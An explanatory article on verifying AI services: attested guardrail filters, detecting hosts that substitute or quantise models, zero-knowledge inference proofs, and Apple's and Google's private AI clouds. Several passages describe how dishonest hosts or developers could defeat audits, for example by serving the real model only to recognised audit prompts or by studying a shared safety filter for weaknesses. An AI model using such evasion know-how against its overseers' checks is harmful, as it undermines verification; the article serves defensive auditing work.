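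Users who want to check the whole enclave image also depend on files that Amazon supplies. Trail of Bits compared Amazon's prebuilt start-up program and attestation driver with versions built from Amazon's published source code, and the hashes didn't match. It didn't report finding anything malicious, and harmless build differences could explain the mismatch. But a user would have to investigate the differences or accept the files on trust.

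### Who decides which filters are good enough

Few chatbot users will read a filter's code, and Jin and colleagues don't expect them to. They recommend that users demand proofs for "best-practice" open-source filters and wrappers, which they expect the community to identify through research, shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. They don't propose an organisation to maintain a list of these tools or settle disagreements about it.

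Somebody would also have to turn the list into reference values. Sahara AI says that users can calculate the expected measurement from the developer's released enclave image or reproduce it from source code. Xie and colleagues accept a measurement as evidence of good code only if it can be traced to audited source that others can rebuild. AI may make such audits cheaper. Two coding agents found most of the flaws that Xie and colleagues planted in their own system's code. A code audit doesn't establish whether a filter recognises misleading financial advice, because a filter can be inaccurate even when its code has no flaws.

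A financial regulator could test several filters, publish the measurements of those it accepts, and require investment agents to attach a proof to each answer. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on an auditor, but their system still needs someone to judge the filter. The main advantage is that one review of a public filter can serve every developer who uses it, and the reviewer never has to see the developers' private agents. The disadvantage is that dishonest developers could all study the same filter for weaknesses.

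Keeping the filter secret from those developers would make it harder to defeat, but users would then have nothing to compare the measurement with. They would have to trust whoever supplied the reference value, as Imamura (2026) observes in *Attestable Audit*. Imamura proposes auditing the secret source code automatically inside a TEE, then linking the result to the program built from it. A specialist company could in principle sell such a filter without showing its code to the developers who run it or to their users. However, the audits Imamura describes mostly examine the code, so they might find a crash or a security hole but not that the filter misses half of unsafe answers. Attested benchmark audits, in which a TEE certifies test results, could measure the filter's accuracy, but someone would still have to choose the test questions and decide what score is good enough.

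## Hosted models: checking that the model served is the model sold

The wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail could prove that it had sent text to OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies, but not which model had answered. Anyone who pays for a hosted model has the same problem. The customer sends a request to an endpoint, a web address where a host offers a named model, and gets back text. The host could save money by running a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the right one, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so needs less memory. The reply includes a model name, but the host's software fills it in. Reading the answers doesn't help much either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals by their text, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

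### How often hosts serve something different

In the summer of 2024, nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin could run the original models themselves and compare the answers (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Of the 31 endpoints they tested, 11 gave measurably different answers. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them differed from those of the advertised Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

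In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested for a cruder difference, whether the host was serving another model altogether. When asked to name a smell or a poet in one word, each model tends to repeat its own unusual answers, and 40 answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. In October 2026 Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model advertised. The audit cost $7.20. The result doesn't show that all 92 endpoints were faithful, because a quantised copy of the right model would probably have passed too. In a finer test, 18 of the 92 differed from other hosts of the same model.

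The problem is much worse among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" used in the code behind 187 academic papers. These services resell closed models without saying how they get access. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When tested on models the researchers ran themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Some of the 11 mismatches don't look like cost-cutting, since one service's GPT-5-mini resembled the larger GPT-5. Endpoints that passed could still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

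Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price gave different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 reseller-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, the result for seven pairs had changed, either from showing a difference from the official service to showing none, or the reverse.

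Nobody has tested a random sample of hosts, so the overall rate of substitution is unknown. The evidence suggests that customers of openly listed hosts usually get the right model, though sometimes in an altered form, and that buying from a discount reseller is much riskier.

### Telling fraud from mistakes

A difference in the answers can have many causes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes five kinds of host behaviour:

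- running the right weights with slightly different software
- quantising without making it clear
- occasionally sending requests to a degraded copy
- serving another model under the claimed name
- recognising audits and giving the real model only to the auditor

An honest host can easily end up in the first group. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, kept hearing that its models scored badly on other companies' servers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who had good reason to get it right. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in a test without a formatting error, but the engineer found tool calling "broken" out of the box when running the same model on vLLM, a popular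 open-source program for serving models.

Two of Parikh's four mismatches show how much work it takes to find the cause. One endpoint was advertised as Kimi K2.5 but answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. It also replied without reasoning, and when Parikh turned off reasoning at other hosts, their copies of K2.5 answered like K2 as well. The endpoint was probably running K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

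The other endpoint was listed as serving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, and some gave Gemma 4 as the model's name. The billing records confirmed the mismatch. Hosts charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and each model family divides text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly what Gemma 4 uses, while Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Within a week, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. The mismatch doesn't show intent, because someone could have pointed the endpoint at the wrong model by accident.

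Five of the resellers that Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The resellers may have added long hidden instructions or inflated the count, but the bills don't show which.

Moonshot now publishes six checks for hosts of its models and plans a public table of results. Running the checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. They are probably the best remedy for honest mistakes, because a host can use the results to see what to fix. They offer little protection from a dishonest host, which could recognise the published tests and run the correct model only for them.

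Customers can make disputes easier to settle by agreeing a contract that specifies more than the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's routine changes can alter a model's behaviour while the label stays the same and the provider sincerely regards it as the same model. If the contract specifies the weights, precision, reasoning setting and any added instructions, a difference in any of them is a breach, whatever the host intended.

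### Comparing answers statistically

A model usually gives different answers when it receives the same prompt twice, so comparing single answers proves little. Gao and colleagues compare many. The auditor sends each of about 25 prompts ten times to the endpoint and ten times to a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same character. Let A be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, B for two from the endpoint, and C for one from each. The test calculates

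A + B − 2C

If the endpoint and the copy run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If A and B are 12 but C is 9, the result is 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups, recalculate, and repeat a thousand times. If very few shuffles give a result that large, the endpoint and the copy differ.

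In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77% of trials. Auditing a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar per test, and the host didn't have to cooperate or know about it. The test is the obvious first check for a customer who suspects that the host has substituted an entirely different model.

A host can defeat the test by substituting another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues used a quantised model for 20% of answers, the test did no better than chance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of requests a host has substituted. But a host that recognises the auditor's prompts can send those to the real model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers an even more capable host, which imitates the real model's answers to short questions.

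Statistical tests can also wrongly flag honest hosts. Many hosts add their own instructions before the customer's message, which changes the wording of the answers but not the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, found that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected 67% of correctly served models in this situation. The alternative proposed in *AgentProv* uses the model's choices between equivalent tools, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email, and wrongly rejected 7%.

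The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can run a copy of an open model, and an auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can use the developer's own service instead. When the developer of a closed model is its only host, outsiders can compare the service only with its own past answers. Even a good comparison may not show why answers differ. Mistral Small 3.2 is an open model, so Parikh could compare the endpoint run by its French developer, Mistral AI, with other companies' copies. The endpoint's answers differed from theirs and in two of three runs were closest to those of a later Mistral model, but Parikh could not determine whether Mistral had switched models or only added some instructions.

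### Recomputing a sample of responses

A customer can also check individual answers by having a second, trusted machine run the agreed model on the same request. Checking takes less time than the original run because the trusted machine has the whole answer and can process its tokens together, while the host had to generate them one at a time.

Checking a random sample is often enough. Suppose the host substitutes a share p of its responses, and the customer picks n of them at random, after receiving them, and checks each with a perfect test. One check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. All n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

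1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 50, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the customer catches the host about 92% of the time.

| Share substituted | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

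As a rule of thumb, if a fraction p of responses would fail a check, checking about 3/p responses at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of responses, so sampling suits large customers. Three hundred checks work about as well for ten million responses as for ten thousand.

Real tests miss some substitutions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of checks a customer needs as about ln(1/δ)/(pq), where p is the share of responses that are substituted, q is the fraction of those the test recognises, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the cheating. If p is 5%, a perfect test needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of catching the cheating, while a test that recognises a tenth of substitutions needs about 600. Tests can also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers,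 300 checks of an honest host will produce about three flags.

The main weakness of this test is that the same model often gives different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch does not prove that the host departed from the agreed model or settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two open models, with randomness turned off, and the answers never matched exactly. Outputs can vary even on a single installation. Parikh cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of Qwen3 235B with randomness turned off produced 80 different answers.

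Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three-digit arithmetic, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds up to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two candidates are almost tied, and everything after that word may change too.

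Hosts can remove this variation with routines that add in the same order at any load, though these are usually slower. The checker must then run the same routines. If the answers involve random choices, the host must also disclose the random seed, the number that determines those choices, so that the checker can repeat them. Wu and colleagues describe a method, Token-DiFR, that uses shared seeds in this way.

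Without deterministic inference, the checker has to allow for small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* does this by having the host save a fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, the fingerprints revealed every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of GPU. With any allowance for rounding, a dishonest host could still substitute a model whose calculations are close enough to the original's. Deterministic inference makes this harder.

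Recomputation fails if the host knows which responses the customer will check. Under *VeriLLM* (2025), the host commits to its intermediate calculations before a random draw it can't predict selects the parts to recheck. The checker also has to know about any instructions the host added, or an answer from the correct model will look wrong.

Checking 1% of responses adds at most about 1% to the computation, but the checker needs the model's weights and a machine large enough to hold the whole model. The developer of a closed model would have to give the weights to a checker that both sides trust, and few developers are likely to do this for an ordinary customer.

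### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The host publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the customer's request. Software expresses the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations, and the proof is built so that a few random checks would almost certainly expose a false proof. The customer can check the proof without a trusted chip or a copy of the model.

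The obstacle has always been the computation needed to produce the proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. By 2025, a system by Tiancheng Xie, Tao Lu and colleagues took 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a single processor core, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

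In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in under 100 seconds, and the proof took 0.28 seconds to check. Then in August 2026, Attestable published results for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. Attestable is an Israeli startup that three mathematicians founded in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. The company hopes that AI labs and governments will use its proofs to show each other how they run their systems.

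According to noze, Attestable's technical post gives a speed of 53 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 GPU for a 16,000-token sequence, and 77 per second for four 4,000-token sequences. If the first figure covers the whole process, proving the longer sequence takes about five minutes. The post does not state the total proving time or the memory required. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, far larger than the answers they accompany, and take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check.

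Two limits matter to customers. The system handles at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can normally take in. It also converts the model's matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, to 8-bit integers. Such quantisation is one of the changes customers want to detect, so for now a host could prove that it ran an 8-bit version but not that it ran the full-precision model. Attestable says both limits are temporary.

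A sound proof system leaves a dishonest host few ways to cheat. The host could exploit an error in the proof system or its code, and outsiders couldn't look for such errors in Attestable's system because its August post didn't name the one it uses. The host could also commit to the wrong weights at the start, so someone the customer trusts, such as the model's developer or an auditor, has to confirm that the commitment matches the model being sold. Attestation similarly requires someone to supply reference values.

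### Attestation and its overhead

With attestation, the host runs the model inside a TEE that covers both the main processor and the GPU. Nvidia GPUs have supported this since the Hopper generation. The measurement has to include the serving software and a hash of the weights. Cai and colleagues compared the same server with and without this protection.

| | Zero-knowledge proofs (Attestable, from noze) | TEE (Cai and colleagues) |
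|---|---|---|
| Model, on one H100 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
| Speed with one request | 53 tokens per second | 99 tokens per second, down from 117 |
| Speed with several | 77 tokens per second for 4 | 943 tokens per second for 64, down from 971 |
| Loss of speed | No figure | 15% for one request, 3% for 64 |
| Whom the customer must trust | Whoever vouches for the commitment and the proof system | The chip maker and whoever sets the reference values |

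The models and workloads differ too much to compare speeds directly. But a host can tolerate a 3% loss of speed on a busy server, and a TEE can run the model without converting it to 8-bit integers. If the customer is willing to trust the chip, attestation is the lower-overhead way to get evidence for every response.

A host could still exploit the usual weaknesses of TEEs by attacking the chip physically or answering from a second server that it hasn't attested. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software would have to be open source and that somebody would have to distribute the correct hashes of the weights.

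Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both require the host's cooperation. Without it, a customer can still run statistical tests, or recompute answers if the model is open, and can switch hosts if it wants stronger evidence.

### When random checks are enough

Random checks suit a customer that sends many requests and mainly wants to get what it pays for, provided the host has something to lose. Suppose a contract refunds a month's fees after one confirmed substitution, and the customer checks 300 responses a month with a reliable test. A host that substitutes 1% of responses saves at most 1% of its computing costs and has a 95% chance of having to refund the month's fees. The refund clause is a weaker deterrent for a reseller that can disappear, as four of the 17 shadow APIs studied by Zhang and colleagues had done by the time they wrote their paper.

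Sampling is a poor safeguard when a single answer can do serious harm. If a host substitutes one response in 10,000, 300 checks will miss it 97% of the time, and that response might be the advice a hospital used to set a drug dose. Checks made weeks later also come too late for the patient. For decisions like this, the customer needs evidence about each answer before acting on it, such as the signed responses in Proof-of-Guardrail, and its software should reject answers without valid evidence.

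If the model is open and such decisions are rare, the hospital could recompute each of these answers on its own machine. With a closed model, it would need attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Waiting several minutes for a proof would be tolerable for reviewing a treatment plan, but not for a chatbot or an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row. For those uses, attestation is currently the more realistic choice.

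## Apple's and Google's private AI clouds: promises that a user's device can check

When an AI request is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to a larger model on a server, often together with the owner's messages, photos or emails. Apple and Google both promise that nobody except the user can read this data on the server, not even their own staff. Customers of a cloud company normally can't check such a promise. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how it can be broken unintentionally. A software update may start logging private data, or an engineer rescuing data from a failing server may copy some of it. End-to-end encryption, which prevents messaging services from reading their users' messages, doesn't help here because the model needs the unencrypted request to answer it.

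Apple and Google both use attestation. An iPhone checks the server's evidence itself before sending a request. For Google's service, a system inside Google does most of the checking, so the user has to take more on trust.

### How an iPhone chooses a server

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) began in 2024, on servers with Apple's own chips and a stripped-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple left out administrators' usual remote login tools, and only a few predefined kinds of log entry can leave a server. Each server also needs a certificate for a key tied to its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the chip. Before issuing the certificate, Apple takes high-resolution images of the server's components at the factory, seals the server, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

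From there, five steps turn Apple's promise into something a phone can check:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each new software release to a public, append-only log.
2. It publishes the release itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first.
3. When an iPhone has a request to send, Apple's load balancer offers it a small set of servers.
4. The iPhone checks each server's certificate and confirms that the attested measurements match a release in the log.
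5. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.

This is key release on attestation, with the user holding the secret. Unlike an AI developer that encrypts its own model's weights, Apple has no other copy of the request, so a server that fails the check cannot read it. Because the check happens before the server can read the request, this design also avoids a weakness of Proof-of-Guardrail, where the agent had already seen the question by the time the user received a proof.

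### What the public log adds

An iPhone will use a server's software only if that release has appeared in the public log. If the phone checked only for Apple's signature, Apple could sign a special version for a single server and the phone would accept it.

A phone can check this without downloading the whole log. Logs of this kind commonly use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. If four releases have the hashes a, b, c and d, the last hash, called the root, is

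root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

The log's keeper signs the root. To prove that c is in the log, the keeper supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The phone calculates the root from c and these two values, then compares it with the signed one. The proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so an outsider who saved yesterday's root would notice if the keeper had deleted a release.

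The log can't reveal a physical attack on a server. Someone who had broken into one server might try to steer a particular person's requests to it, so Apple makes this harder by hiding who sent each request. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user, and the load balancer picks the set of servers without knowing who sent the request. An attacker targeting one person would have to compromise a large part of the system, which somebody would be more likely to notice.

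### Apple's move onto Google's servers

Shrivastava's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that Apple and Google agreed in January 2026 to base Apple's next models on Gemini. On 8 June Apple announced that it would also run its most demanding requests in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the Private Cloud Compute software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

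Apple relies on more than TEEs to keep Google's administrators out. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect every layer of software on these servers, including the host's operating system. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines it uses. For components that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

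MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple would add these protections gradually during beta testing, and Apple promised to give details of a research programme later in the year. The system has also grown. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to company documents, reports that Apple greatly expanded its online security guide on 7 July and that the guide now covers agents that use tools, image generation and descriptions of home security videos. One agent keeps a limited amount of information between requests, although "stateless computation" is still among Apple's core requirements. Researchers checking Apple's promise therefore have to understand much more than a server that handles each request without keeping any data.

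### Google's gatekeeper

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its first uses included Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on the Pixel 10, and summaries in the Recorder app, according to TechInformed. A request first goes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's IP address. It then reaches a front-end server running in a TEE on an AMD processor. Other protected servers pass it to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and apply a safety filter to the answer.

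Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how the phone gets assurance about the front-end server:

1. The phone's software contains a public key. Google stores the matching private key in an internal service called Keystore.
2. The front-end server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the system that manages computing jobs across Google's network.
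3. If the attestation passes, Borg Prime gives the server a signed token that is valid for a limited time.
4. Keystore uses the private key on the server's behalf only if the server has this token.

The other servers that handle the request also recognise each other by tokens from Borg Prime.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the phone and the front-end server as attesting to each other. In NCC's account, the phone actually checks that the server can use Google's key, and the user has to trust that Borg Prime examined the attestation properly. Borg Prime compares attestations with Google's internal reference values. Google is therefore the operator, the verifier and the provider of reference values, so a user who accepts the result is relying on Google's word.

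Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic, but nobody can recover a program from its hash. Anderson and colleagues found that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to compare the programs with their published hashes, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether someone had compromised the system. Google promised that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server.

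| Step | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a release | Measurements in a public log | Hashes in a published ledger |
| Opening the software to inspection | Anyone can download the production images, and the source code of some parts | Auditors whom Google admits |
| Checking the attestation | The user's device | Borg Prime, inside Google |
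| Protecting the request | The device encrypts it to particular attested servers | The device encrypts it to a service whose key Google stores |
| Hiding the user's identity | Outside relay and single-use credentials | Outside relay and anonymous tokens |
| Supplying the AI chips | Apple, and since June 2026 also Nvidia | Google |

### NCC's review of Google's system

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project: 21 on the overall architecture, 20 on attestation and the encrypted connections, 44 on components such as the relay, the ledger and the front-end server, and 15 on the public report. Google left two important parts out of the scope, the AMD-based TEE platform and the phone apps that use the service.

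NCC reported 11 findings, three of medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would have let an attacker overload the software that handles connections, which could interrupt the service but not expose anyone's data. The third was that Google could sometimes use timing to guess who sent a request. Before a phone sends a request, it identifies itself to a separate Google server to get an anonymous token. If only one phone did this shortly before a request arrived, Google could guess that the request came from that phone. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents might also stand out.

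The report's final table lists all 11 findings as "Reported", so it doesn't confirm a fix for any of them. Google said it was working on the two overload problems. On timing, it replied that the large number of users makes it hard to single one out, though NCC understood that a further remedy was in development. Google also said it had fixed a tool for checking ledger entries, which NCC had criticised separately from the 11 findings. The tool repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could have made a fake entry look valid.

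Some risks would remain even after Google fixed everything. Google and its relay company could together work out who had sent a request. Their contract forbids this, and NCC thought it would most likely happen through a court order. The larger risk is that Borg Prime could issue a token to an altered front-end server that sent copies of users' data elsewhere. According to NCC, this could happen "only if Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The system gives users strong protection from a rogue administrator, but a regulator investigating Google would need protection from the whole organisation.

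NCC considers Google's power unavoidable because whoever builds the AI chip could design it to leak data, and because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for large models. This is a good argument about the chip, but it isn't a reason for Google to check the attestation too. Apple also builds chips, and its phones check the attestation themselves.

NCC also had to rely on Google for some of its evidence. To show that a crash would not save users' data to a file, Google's staff crashed three programs while the consultants watched by screenshare. The consultants looked only briefly at more than 370 connections to other Google services. They reported few obvious privacy problems, but a hundred days was not enough for outsiders to check a system this large without the company's help.

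Apple's system has had a narrower public audit. EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls over how it prepares and certifies PCC servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit didn't assess Apple's AI services, and the period it covered ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Under a notice at the front, ordinary readers may read the report but not rely on it.

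### Flaws that reviewers found in WhatsApp's service

Published reviews of Meta's Private Processing, which can summarise WhatsApp messages, show more clearly how this kind of design goes wrong. As in Apple's system, the user's phone checks the server's measurements against a log before it sends anything private. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) says that Cloudflare keeps the log.

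NCC spent 115 person-days reviewing the service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. Meta left one low-risk finding open because of planned development and accepted the risk of the other four. One of the fixed flaws was that the phone didn't check whether the proof that a release was in the log was recent, so an attacker could have kept running an old release with known security holes indefinitely. An append-only log never drops a bad release, so the phone needs another way to learn that a release is out of date.

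A separate audit found 28 issues, eight of high severity, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

Several of the flaws would have let an attacker take control without changing the measurement. The servers loaded some settings after the TEE had taken the measurement, so a malicious employee could have added a setting that made the server load hostile code at start-up, perhaps to copy every message. Users' phones would not have detected it. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. Whoever controlled the host could have added fake devices to these tables to gain access to the protected memory. Phones also accepted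 the AMD firmware's own report of its security patch level, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta changed the check to use a certificate signed by AMD.

Trail of Bits regards these as mistakes in building the system, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to repeat them. That seems right, but it doesn't help users much, because a phone that compares the measurement with the log can't detect that something important was never measured.

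### Tying the proof to the user's connection

A phone also must confirm that the server it has checked is the one it is talking to. Browsers and apps use a protocol called TLS to encrypt a connection and confirm the identity of the service at the other end. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that the TLS identity check and attestation can both succeed even when they apply to different machines.

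Suppose an attacker has obtained valid credentials for the service and runs a server without a TEE. When a phone requests attestation, the attacker forwards the request to a genuine server and returns its response. The signature, the measurement and even the nonce are correct. If nothing links that response to the phone's connection, the phone then sends the user's messages to the attacker.

The usual way to stop a machine from passing off another server's attestation as its own is to include the connection's public key in the signed report. Apple's design works on the same principle. The iPhone encrypts the request to a key that belongs to the attested server, so a machine that only forwards the attestation can't read the request.

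Keys can leak, however. Trail of Bits found that the reports from WhatsApp's servers contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server anywhere in the world to deceive users from then on. Meta now includes in the report a random number that the phone generates for each connection. Trail of Bits recommends attesting to a value calculated from the whole opening exchange between phone and server, to tie the report to everything the two sides have agreed.

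NCC found a weakness of this kind at Google, where the protocol between phone and front-end server didn't verify a complete record of the exchange. NCC rated the risk low, and Google was designing a fix. NCC also noticed that a function for checking the link between attestation and connection reported success when there was no successful attestation to check. This shouldn't arise in normal use, but NCC advised Google to consider making the function report failure instead. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that researchers had found a weakness in widely used attestation protocols that could let an attacker divert a connection to a compromised machine.

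### When one company controls every part

Apple designed the original PCC chips, certifies the servers, writes their software, runs the log and writes the iPhone software that checks all of this. Google's role in its own service is similar, and its *Private AI Compute* advertises "One integrated Google tech stack" as an advantage. A user who suspects the company itself might reasonably doubt a signature from the company's own chip.

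The best reply is that a public log makes secret changes detectable. Suppose a government ordered Apple to copy one dissident's requests. Apple would need a server release that copied requests, and iPhones wouldn't send requests to servers running that release until it was in the log, where the entry would stay permanently. Apple would then have to publish the software or leave researchers wondering why it hadn't. The load balancer can't identify the dissident's requests, so Apple would probably have to run the altered release on many servers.

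This reply depends first on the phone continuing to check the log. Apple could remove the check in an iPhone update, and the change would not appear in the server log. Researchers could look for it in the update, and Apple has published source code for the part of the iPhone's software that enforces the rule. Meta hasn't published the WhatsApp app's source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that verifying the app's behaviour would take significant analysis and that users must trust Meta's process for building it.

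Everyone must also see the same log. A dishonest log keeper could show researchers a clean version while showing a targeted phone a version with an extra release. People can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received, if enough of them do so. Meta's use of Cloudflare is an improvement because Meta would need another company's help to show different users different logs.

The hardware certificates are probably the most serious gap in Apple's original design. If Apple certified a key that was not inside a genuine Secure Enclave, whoever held the key could sign the measurement of a logged release while running different software, and the log would show no sign of it. The outside observer and EY's audit provide some assurance that Apple doesn't do this, but a user can't check it. Apple's move to Google's data centres may help, because two independent vendors vouch for the most sensitive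 components there and Apple could no longer forge all of the evidence alone.

The log also has to cover everything that can change how the software behaves, including settings like the ones WhatsApp left unmeasured. NCC couldn't readily tell whether Google's ledger covered all the configuration files that mattered for security.

Finally, somebody has to inspect the software, because the log only preserves evidence. Apple has done the most to encourage this. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac, modifying it and checking the log's consistency. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that remotely runs code of the attacker's choice with unrestricted permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network. But it has published source code for only some components, so researchers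 have to work out what the rest does from the machine code. NCC would like Meta to publish all of its source code and make its builds reproducible, so that anyone could compile the code and get the same measurement. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

A bounty pays only people who find a flaw, so there is no guarantee that anyone examines each new version. A privacy regulator could pay for that work and publish the results. Inspection might also be late, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release that iPhones may already be using. An inspector who then found code that copied requests could expose Apple but couldn't recover the data.

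## Google's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

Apple's and Google's private clouds protect the user's request, but in an outside safety test of a closed model, the evaluator wants to hide its questions and the developer wants to hide its model. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models without showing Google their questions or receiving the model's weights. The test ran in a TEE on Google's cloud, so its value to someone who doubts Google depends on how much of the protection Google supplied.

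### Secret questions and secret weights

Evaluators normally test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers, which receive them in readable form. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model may do well only because it has seen them before. This can happen by accident, for instance if a team collecting training data picks up old logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites a 2024 study as strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise by contract not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator can't check whether they comply.

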